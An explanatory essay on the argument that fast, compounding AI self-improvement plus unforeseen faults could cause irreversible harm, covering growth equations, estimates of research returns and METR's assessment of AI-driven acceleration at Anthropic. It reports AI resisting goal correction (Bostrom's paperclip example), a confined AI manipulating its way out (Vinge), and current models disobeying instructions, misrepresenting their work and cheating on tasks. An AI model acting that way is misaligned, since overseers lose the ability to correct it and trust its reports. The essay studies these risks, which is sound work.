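# Rapid AI capability growth and unintended side effects as a source of superintelligence risk

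## The argument and its four premises

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best human performance in almost every intellectual task. Nobody has built one yet. One family of arguments that building one would be dangerous rests on two developments happening together. The first is that AI improves at a compounding rate, because AI systems help to make better AI systems. The second is that the systems companies build along the way do harm that nobody intended or foresaw. If AI improves faster than people can find and repair its faults, then eventually a system powerful enough to do irreversible damage will have an unrepaired fault.

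As premises and a conclusion, the argument goes like this:

1. Growth: AI progress compounds, and it takes AI systems far beyond human ability.
2. Side effects: building and using these systems causes harms that their makers neither aimed at nor predicted.
3. Correction: remedies lag behind growth, so stronger systems arrive before people have fixed the faults in the weaker ones.
4. Severity: an uncorrected fault in a strong enough system can do irreversible harm.

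Conclusion: growth of this kind carries a serious risk of irreversible harm that nobody meant to cause.

The argument needs all four premises, but it does not need a malicious developer or a hostile machine. Fast growth alone harms nobody. If AI systems improved a hundredfold in a year and did what people needed, the main result would be earlier cures and cheaper goods. Unforeseen faults alone are normal in engineering. Cars, drugs and bridges have all had them, and somebody usually notices, works out the cause and changes the design. Slow repairs are tolerable when the fault is minor, as is a catastrophic fault that testers catch in time.

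In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) explained why trial and error might fail here. People learned to manage car accidents, epidemics and industrial disasters that way, and humanity recovered from each of them, terrible as they were. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential, which would leave no chance to learn from the error. Together, the correction and severity premises therefore rule out the recovery and learning that make side effects tolerable elsewhere.

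Moderate doubts about each premise also compound. Someone who gives each premise a 60 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together about a 13 per cent chance. That is far from certainty, but still much higher than the risk anyone would accept from a power station.

### How companies build, test and release AI systems

The side-effects premise is easier to understand once one knows that modern AI systems are trained, rather than written instruction by instruction by a programmer. Each system is built around a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers that are set during training. In the first stage, a computer feeds the network enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and has it predict what comes next. After each guess, the computer adjusts the numbers slightly so that later guesses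 improve. Further stages use demonstrations by human experts and then the model's own work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in mathematics and coding, models generate attempts at a problem and learn from whether those attempts succeed. A single training run can take three months or more.

Developers choose the data, the training procedure and the scoring rule, but they do not write the resulting behaviour. If the score depends on passing an automatic test, training strengthens whatever behaviour passes, whether or not the developers intended it.

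Before releasing a model, developers run it on problems with known answers, check it for dangerous abilities such as breaking into computer systems, and try to provoke bad behaviour. These tests cannot cover everything that millions of users will ask for. Companies also use new systems in-house first, which is called internal deployment, and Chan and colleagues warn that this could automate a great deal of AI research without outsiders seeing it. Companies then release the model to the public through an app, through a paid connection to other firms' software, or as a file of the network's numbers that anyone can download. If a fault turns up later, the developer can retrain the model, add a filter or withdraw the model, but nobody can recall downloaded copies.

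Many models now work as agents. Software around the model lets it repeatedly run programs, read the results and choose the next step, often without a person approving each step.

### Superintelligence, self-improvement and explosion

Bostrom gave an early definition of superintelligence in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) as an intellect far better than the cleverest people at nearly everything, including science, social skills and wisdom. The chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify because it could only play chess. The scientific community does not qualify either, because it is worse than single humans at many things, such as holding a real-time conversation. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers suggests a more demanding standard, under which a superintelligence is at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse.

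Recursive self-improvement means AI systems helping to build better AI systems, which then help to build still better ones. How much help counts is unsettled. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a working group that met in October 2026 to list the conditions under which it would be acceptable to go ahead, and soon had to clarify what its members meant by the term. Conitzer observes that if the term applies even when people still carry out some of the steps, recursive self-improvement is already happening. As a small experiment, he asked an AI system, as an ordinary user, to train the largest language model it could from scratch. It did so from one prompt, then made improvements when he asked for them. The new model was far weaker than the one that built it, so the experiment showed that AI can carry out many of the steps, but not whether it can build a system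 better than itself.

Self-improvement could fizzle out, or it could lead to an intelligence explosion, an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The four-premise argument needs only an explosion in this sense. Some writers use the term, or its near-synonym "singularity", for something much stronger. Chalmers works through a case in which each generation of machines designs a successor that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. The first step takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, so that infinitely many generations pass within four years. He immediately adds that physics rules this out.

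### Where the premises came from

The best-known source for the growth premise is a passage in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a 1965 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

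Every step in Good's argument concerns ability. He doesn't discuss faults, how fast people repair them, or what harm an unrepaired one might do, so his reasoning, even if sound, supports only the growth premise. He was also hopeful, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

The passage ends with a condition that people who quote it often leave out, as the filmmaker James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. The machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thus conceded that control might fail, but he gave no reason to expect that it would. He had been blunter in an earlier report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), writing that the explosion might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important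 thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. By 1998 he had turned pessimistic. In a biographical note that Barrat obtained, Good suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should read "extinction", because international competition would prevent anyone from stopping the machines.

The other three premises were in print before the 1965 paper, but without the premise of rapid capability growth. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued that people and machines work on different time scales, so people may understand what a machine was doing only long after it has finished. He was thinking of programs like the checkers player of his day, which could beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. He connected this point about speed to old stories in which magic follows orders literally, such as the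 one about the sorcerer's apprentice, who orders a broom to carry water and nearly drowns because he does not know the spell that stops it. In Wiener's industrial version, a bottle factory runs for maximum output and bankrupts its owner, who learns six months too late that he should have halted production. In his military version, a machine learns from war games whose rules for victory do not match what the country wants, and it sacrifices national survival to win on points. Wiener concluded that where a machine's action is "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to intervene", people had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really want.

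The bottle factory illustrates side effects and late correction but not severity, because it bankrupts only one owner. The war machine illustrates all three. Neither machine designs a better machine, so Wiener's worry does not depend on self-improvement. The idea of a wish carried out too literally did not start with him. Luke Muehlhauser's timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) includes Jack Williamson's 1947 story "With Folded Hands", in which robots ordered to serve people and guard them from harm end up interfering in every part of human life.

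In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, quoted Good, including his condition, and complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences. Vinge thought that improvements would come faster and faster once minds cleverer than ours drove progress. The trigger may surprise even the researchers involved, who believed they were only adjusting some parameters. Vinge also doubted that confinement would work. He compared a confined machine to a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. He also argued that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would make it less able, so competition would favour the dangerous versions. The house analogy assumes that the machine is trying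 to get out, which Vinge does not argue for.

Chalmers split the growth claim into steps that critics can dispute separately. He uses "AI" for human-level intelligence, "AI+" for anything above the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence. He argues that there will be AI before long, that if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, and that if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, which is much more cautious than Vinge, who said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Each step is also qualified by the phrase "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create further ones, such as a war, a ban or disinclination. Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were disinclination and deliberate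 prevention.

The last step, from AI+ to AI++, is Good's inference. It assumes what Chalmers identified as the proportionality thesis, that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If a 10 per cent gain in one generation yields only 5 per cent in the next and 2.5 per cent in the one after, improvement levels off. The thesis is open to question, so Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad questions the thesis, arguing that the case made by Chalmers and Bostrom rests on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth.

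Chalmers lists the end of the human race among the possible dangers in his introduction, and after completing the argument for growth he discusses how a machine's values might go wrong. He notes that the makers of a machine produced by a learning process can influence its values only indirectly, through the starting state and the process itself. Learning was one option among several in 2010, but every leading company now uses it. Good values at the start might not last, since "unforeseen consequences in the creation or enhancement process are always possible". Values also need not be hostile to cause disaster. A system that prized scientific progress and was neutral about human existence would be bad enough in the long run. To slow the process, Chalmers considered giving the first systems a strong aversion to creating successors, so that people could study each generation before allowing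 the next. He called this a "cautious intelligence explosion" and admitted that it was far from foolproof.

Bostrom made the combination famous. In his 2003 essay, he suggests that AI might go from roughly human level to superintelligence in days rather than years. He describes a well-meaning team of programmers who make a mistake in the goal system and create a superintelligence whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips. It starts turning first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. Wiener's operators fail to correct their machines because they are too slow, whereas correction fails in Bostrom's example because the machine resists any attempt to change its goal.

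His 2014 book *Superintelligence* develops the same idea. According to a summary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Bostrom holds that if a superintelligence had a decisive advantage over all rivals, even a minor error in its goals could lead to spectacular failure. He calls one form of failure perverse instantiation, in which the machine meets its stated goal in a way its makers never wanted. For example, a machine told to make people smile might paralyse their facial muscles. Bostrom also thought it safer for the research to go slowly, according to Reason magazine's review.

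A natural objection is that a machine clever enough to do this would know that nobody meant it. The usual reply is that a machine can know what people meant without aiming for it. For that reason, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described "Do-What-I-Mean" software as a major technical challenge in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*. Current models are fairly good at working out what people mean, which makes the image of a literal-minded genie look dated. But they still sometimes cheat on tasks, so the reply still applies.

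For most of this history, the growth premise concerned machines that nobody knew how to build. As of late 2026, AI agents write most of the code at the leading laboratories and finish research and software tasks that take human experts hours to days. The best systems of 2023 managed tasks of a few seconds. Chan and colleagues report that the AI-written share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. Conitzer finds it very hard to name a concrete task that AI researchers would still call safely out of reach. None of these systems is a superintelligence, however. They sometimes disobey instructions and misrepresent their own work, and OpenAI's GPT-6 failed some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

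## How AI could speed up its own development: the growth models

AI systems that write most of a laboratory's code make its research faster, but this could be a one-off gain, with the team doubling its speed once and staying there. The growth premise holds only if progress compounds, with each improvement making the next one come sooner. Economists have a standard model for working out when research behaves like this, and several groups have recently applied it to AI. The answer depends on two opposing effects. Better AI adds research labour, but researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further improvement takes more labour than the last.

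### The feedback loop

The loop has two steps. First, a better AI system can do more research tasks, and faster, so the company has in effect hired more researchers. Second, this bigger workforce builds a better system, and the loop starts again. People still do part of the work in both steps. Most of the growth models describe full automation, when AI can do all of it.

Chan and colleagues estimated how big the workforce could be at that point. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that the leading companies employ. Chan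 and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction.

This assumes that an AI system as good as an expert would need about as much computation to run as today's systems, which may not be true at first. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson point out in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the first such systems might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people, until more efficient versions arrived.

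Researchers can improve AI through better software, which covers training methods, data, code and the programs around a model, or through more and better chips. Software gains feed back into the loop almost at once, because the company can run the improved system on the chips it already has. Hardware gains take longer, because factories and data centres take years to build. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also includes a loop through money in its fullest model, in which more capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. The hardware and money loops would both add to the acceleration, but more slowly than the software loop.

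Forethought therefore asked more narrowly whether progress could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, a scenario it calls a software intelligence explosion. If this is possible, a chip shortage would not guarantee slow progress. Rules that monitor AI by counting chips would also miss much of the progress, because the same chips would be running increasingly capable systems.

### When the loop speeds up and when it fizzles

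The growing difficulty of research does not rule out an intelligence explosion, as a toy model from Forethought shows. In the model, one AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers contain enough new ideas to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two systems.

Now suppose the second doubling takes six papers, which two systems need three months to write. If the third doubling takes 18 papers, the four systems then available need four and a half months. Software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

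If the second doubling takes only three papers, however, two systems finish them in a month and a half. The third doubling takes four and a half papers, and four systems write those in just over a month. Ideas are still getting harder to find, but progress accelerates because the workforce grows faster than the difficulty does. At the tipping point, each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last, so every doubling takes two months.

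### The standard equation

The same contest appears in a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A stand for software quality, usually measured by how little computing power is needed to reach a given level of ability. By one simple measure that Cunningham and colleagues use, the computing power needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so A rose 700-fold. Let E stand for effective research labour, whether human or AI. Leaving out a constant that only sets the units, the model is:

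dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left-hand side is the speed at which software quality rises. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers speed up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, they make it less than twice as fast, because they duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other.

The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, A^(−β) × E^λ. If the number of researchers stays the same and β is 1, every doubling of A halves the growth rate. This is roughly why steady progress in most industries has required more and more researchers.

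Full automation changes the equation because the researchers are now made of software. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, then E grows in proportion to A, or E = kA for some constant k. Substituting this into the equation gives:

dA/dt = k^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

and the proportional growth rate becomes k^λ × A^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller than β, the growth rate falls. Researchers usually write the condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. Acceleration requires r to be above 1. At exactly 1, growth stays exponential.

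Cunningham and colleagues reach the same threshold by adding up feedback effects. A 1 per cent rise in A changes the speed of progress by 1−β per cent directly, through the stock of ideas already found, and by λ per cent through the larger workforce. If these add up to more than 1 per cent, progress accelerates with no further outside help. The method also works for models with many more feedback loops, such as the one through money. It also shows a gap in Good's argument. If machines can do all the research, then E = kA, but that doesn't guarantee that λ is greater than β.

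### Measuring r from the past

Nobody has yet observed fully automated AI research, so estimates of r come from the years when people did the research. In that period, software improved at a roughly steady rate while research effort grew. According to the equation, this requires A to double λ/β times for every doubling of E. So r is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of research effort.

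Ho and Whitfill (2025) made this calculation for the research group Epoch AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They covered computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and reward. They measured effort by the number of published papers, and output by estimates of how fast training had become more efficient. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models.

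The estimates are very uncertain. For language models, the 90 per cent credible interval, which has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value if the model is right, runs from 1.07 to 3.21. For the other two fields the intervals are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so they include both a strong explosion and a clear fizzle. Even these ranges may be too narrow, because they assume the measurements are accurate. Counting papers on language models, for example, leaves out ideas from other fields, although one design feature of modern language models owes much to work in computer vision. The figure for output is also a single average growth rate, with no year-by-year record to check it against.

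A second method in the same article measures effort by OpenAI's spending and staff from 2022 to 2025. Software efficiency doubled about 1.6 times a year. OpenAI's spending on computing doubled about 1.9 times a year, and its staff about 1.2 times. If computing counts for two thirds of the research input, which is roughly its share of the research budget, total input doubled about 1.7 times a year. That puts r slightly below 1, so two reasonable ways of measuring effort give results on opposite sides of the threshold.

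Estimates from other areas of software vary just as much. Forethought lists central values of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve a class of logic problems. Its own best guess for AI was between 1 and 4, which it lowered to between 0.5 and 2 to account for growth in computing power in the historical data.

### What an r of 1.39 would mean

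To show how fast acceleration could be, Chan and colleagues averaged the central estimates for the three fields, which gave λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling of A doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^1.40, or 2.64. New ideas also become harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^1.01, or 2.01. Together, these effects make the growth rate 1.31 times as high, so each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before.

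In the model, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate of how long software progress alone takes to double training efficiency. The next four take about 3.4, 2.6, 2.0 and 1.5 months, and the ninth takes half a month. All nine take about 17 months. By then software quality is 512 times what it was, and progress is ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

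This calculation assumes that the first doubling takes as long as it does today, but a company that had just acquired millions of AI researchers would probably start out faster. Forethought suggests a first doubling of a month or two. If it took one month, the same nine doublings would take less than four months in total. The calculation also assumes that r stays constant and that nothing else runs short, both of which favor faster growth.

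One of the inputs, a λ of 1.40, is also odd. It means doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.64 times as fast. λ is usually assumed to be at most 1, because extra researchers partly repeat each other's work. Ho and Whitfill themselves call values above 1 unrealistic. They explain that the data are too limited to estimate λ and β accurately on their own, and hope the ratio between them is more reliable.

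If they are right about the ratio, the case for acceleration holds, because it depends only on whether r is above 1. But the 17-month figure does not follow from the ratio, because the speed depends on the gap between λ and β. The table varies λ and adjusts β to match, keeping r at 1.39 and the first doubling at 4.5 months.

| λ | β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
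|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 76% | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 82% | 23 months |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 91% | 44 months |

If extra researchers get in each other's way a good deal, the acceleration takes more than three and a half years to reach the tenfold mark with the same r. That would still be very fast compared with most technologies, but it would give people more than twice as long to respond.

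### More researchers or better ones

The step E = kA would be exact if all progress made AI run more efficiently, because software twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many copies. But much progress makes AI more capable instead. To keep the equation simple, Chan and colleagues assume that a gain in capability is worth a proportional number of extra researchers, which they admit is questionable.

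Extra copies of an AI may be a poor substitute for extra ability. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would probably have little effect on the world. But treating AI progress as only an increase in the number of AI researchers may understate it. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) calls the standard model a "labour explosion" and regards it as something like a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also choose at any point to work on making their successors more intelligent.

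Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models two kinds of progress separately. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research AI gets out of a given amount of computing on those tasks. Neither can replace the other. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. Improving only capability spreads the same computing power over more tasks, so each gets less. An explosion therefore needs returns above 1 on both.

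For capability, Tadepalli used measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures task length by how long a skilled person would need, and tracks the length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. That length has doubled every four to seven months. Tadepalli's central estimate of the return on capability is 3.45, well above the threshold, but the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22. His estimate for efficiency is 1.07 (interval 0.45 to 2.52).

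He ran simulations that drew each uncertain quantity at random from its plausible range, and 49 per cent of them produced an explosion. The figure shouldn't be read as a forecast, partly because the model leaves out any shortage of computing power for experiments. But he keeps λ at or below 1, so an explosion is possible without the unusual value used in the worked example. Most of his remaining uncertainty is about how fast efficiency is really improving. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of the fastest fifth.

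Growth in A is also an imperfect measure of growth in intelligence. Software that is 512 times as efficient is not 512 times as clever, and there is no agreed scale for making such a comparison. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings have risen steadily while their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Both are correct descriptions of the same progress. He adds that even unlimited computing efficiency might not make an AI system better than people at everything. Recent progress has relied heavily on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and performance may level off on other tasks. The equation therefore supports the first half of the growth premise, that progress compounds. The second half, that progress goes far beyond human ability in all areas, also requires the assumption that gains in AI research carry over to other kinds of work.

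### Each loop takes time

When r is above 1, the equation implies that A becomes infinite in a finite time. In the worked example, the time per doubling shrinks so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into about 19 months. Mathematicians call the point where A becomes infinite a singularity. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985, with the same timetable as Chalmers's later example. Computers had been doubling in speed about every two years. Solomonoff reasoned that if AI systems designed them, each doubling would make the designers twice as fast and halve the time to the next, so speed would become infinite after four years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. The usual view is that the equation stops being accurate before that point.

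His own objection is that the equation treats improvement as continuous, as if each AI system were being replaced at every instant by a slightly better one, when real improvement comes in steps. A continuous equation is good enough when the steps are short. For example, when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away, the sound grows louder each time it goes round, and each trip takes about a tenth of a second. The equation is less suitable for AI development because a loop that includes training a new model can take months.

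Ord calls the length of one trip round the loop the generation time, and he proves that A can become infinite by a finite date only if two conditions hold. The generation time must shrink so fast that infinitely many loops fit before that date, and the gains from those loops must add up without limit. Generation times of 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/4, 1/8 and so on shrink fast enough, because they add up to only two years, but 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do not, because their total has no limit.

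If every loop takes at least some minimum time, however short, there is no singularity, because only a finite number of loops can happen before any given date and each adds a finite amount. Growth can still be faster than any exponential. Suppose each loop adds A² to A, a rule that would produce a singularity in the continuous equation. Starting from 2, A goes to 6, 42, 1,806, and then more than 3 million. Those four loops would take one year if each took three months.

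A minimum loop length makes very short doubling times harder to achieve. By the end of Chan and colleagues' example, software doubles every half month. If every improvement had to wait for a three-month training run, each run would have to deliver six doublings at once, a 64-fold gain. Doubling every quarter of a month would require a 4,096-fold gain per run. Gains this large are mathematically possible, but assuming them is a much stronger claim than is apparent from the smooth curve.

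Companies may be able to shorten the loop. For example, Forethought suggests that a company could use a 30-fold gain in training efficiency to train a system ten times as large in a third of the time. Some loops are already very short. An AI system may take seconds to rewrite the software that surrounds it. Ord expects such loops to run out of improvements quickly if the model itself stays the same. He thinks growth could plausibly speed up as automation shortened the loop, settle into a fast but steady exponential once the loop could get no shorter, and finally level off.

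A separate model supports his point about the length of the development cycle. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, borrows the reproduction number from epidemiology. If it is above 1, a small improvement in AI leads to a larger one in the next cycle. Adding researchers and computing power can speed this up, but only to a point. With a reproduction number of 2, for example, the effect of an improvement can at most double each cycle, however much effort a company puts in. To go faster, the company has to shorten the cycle or raise the number. Burtsev also finds that laboratories that learn from each other can pass the threshold of 1 together even when none would alone.

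Ord uses r for the exponent 1+λ−β, while the other papers use it for the ratio λ/β. Both are above 1 in the same cases. With Chan and colleagues' figures, both are also about 1.39, which makes them easy to confuse. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, however, the ratio is 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.5.

### How much growth the risk argument needs

The impossibility of infinite growth refutes only the strongest version of the idea, though some critics treat it as refuting the whole idea. The four-premise argument depends on whether AI improves a great deal before people can repair its faults, and growth far short of a singularity would be enough for that.

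AI software progress might be fast enough to matter even if it slows over time. Forethought works through a case where r is 0.7, well below the threshold for acceleration, and the first doubling takes one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about 30 times better in under a year. That may be close to the current yearly rate of improvement from software and hardware combined, but it would start from systems that could already do all of AI research.

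Those who expect an explosion also generally expect it to be finite. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives a probability of about 60 per cent that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. Ord, who argues that a singularity is unlikely, points out that AI could be dangerous even if the growth curve kept its shape. If automation made progress ten times as fast and the pace then held steady, each year would bring a decade's worth of new capabilities. A fault that took six months to repair would last through what used to be five years of progress.

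## How much AI speeds up AI research today

Estimates from past data put the returns to research effort close to the threshold, some above it and some below. A more direct approach is to examine how much an AI company's own systems speed up its work. METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, did this at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. In November 2026 it concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. This is good evidence that the feedback loop is running, but a company can double its speed without reaching the point where progress keeps accelerating by itself.

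### Two measures of ability

METR defines an AI system's time horizon as the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic gives time horizons of four minutes for its Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for a model released a year later, and 12 hours for one released a year after that. On the older trend, time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. After METR added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones, the trend steepened to about tenfold a year, according to *METR Time Horizons*.

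METR found that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, which is near the limit of what METR's current tests can measure.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, instead combines the results of many standard tests into one number. A point on the index has no everyday meaning, so Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the scale with Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, the version before it, and 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025.

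The choice of test affects whether progress seems to have sped up. Epoch AI found an acceleration around the time companies began training models to reason at length before answering, but one of its four measures showed a steady trend throughout. That test allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. The acceleration also shows that a new training method can speed up progress even if AI does none of the research.

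### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked with Anthropic for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) a week later. The staff could see data including test scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, headcount, surveys and records of how much code each team produced, according to a METR list quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

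The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the capability index. Since October 2025, the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that the company finished training three of the models involved between July and October and had not released them. Anthropic had earlier reported an acceleration of 1.7 times, and METR got a higher figure because it included these three models.

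METR's overall judgement also draws on the interviews and other internal data. It thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. This range reflects the researchers' judgement, so it is wider than the statistical interval around the 1.9.

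METR is confident that more computing power does not explain the acceleration, because the computing power used for training did not start growing faster. It attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On the simplest reading, if Anthropic's pace went from 1 to 2, AI supplied 0.8 of the increase, and the pace would have reached only 1.2 without it. Other causes probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025.

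Outsiders can check very little of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his argument that revealing what drives the speed-up would give other developers a road map. That may be true, but the same information is also commercially valuable to Anthropic. Full publication might not have settled the matter, since METR found that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also turned down a few of METR's requests for data.

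The index could exaggerate the change because it consists mainly of tasks whose answers are easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues call ability at such tasks "narrow" and distinguish it from the broad ability that matters in most jobs. Faster progress in narrow ability could still help AI speed up AI research, since much of that research consists of making code run faster or raising a test score. But it might not improve AI's judgement in areas such as running a business.

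The baseline, Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025, may also have been unusually slow, which would make a normal pace look like an acceleration. If the proper baseline were 25% higher, for example, the 1.9 figure would fall to about 1.5. Infobae notes that METR's estimate could also be too low if AI takes over more research tasks and progress speeds up further.

Even with these doubts, the result matters for Anthropic's safety rules, which include a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The company crosses it if progress is twice as fast as its best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it already has. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from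 automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July 2026 models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### What the companies report about themselves

With Claude writing most of Anthropic's code, the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that if each line were as useful as before, coding agents alone would have more than doubled researchers' productivity in every economic model he tried. Some of his colleagues disagree.

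Staff give higher estimates when asked directly. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people in its research teams, and the median respondent said Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much as they could without AI. By October, staff answering informal polls on the company's chat system put the figure at about 12 times for its best internal model, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers the October polls very weak evidence, partly because people answered them with little thought.

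METR has reasons to distrust such answers. Its early 2025 trial with experienced software developers found that AI made their tasks take 19 per cent longer. Follow-up results from METR (2026) suggest that the effect has since reversed. With AI, tasks took 18 per cent less time for returning developers and 4 per cent less for new recruits, although both intervals include no change. The true gain could be much larger, because the trial missed some of the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI. Some participants report very high speed-ups, but the first trial showed that such reports can be unreliable. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) also criticised the company's staff survey for its sample size and question framing.

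Tests with a fixed goal avoid this problem. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, the best model achieved a threefold speed-up on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview had achieved a 52-fold speed-up. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so similar gains are unlikely in a real training run, but the comparison between the models and the human is fair.

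Anthropic has also had a group of Claude agents run a whole research project on whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

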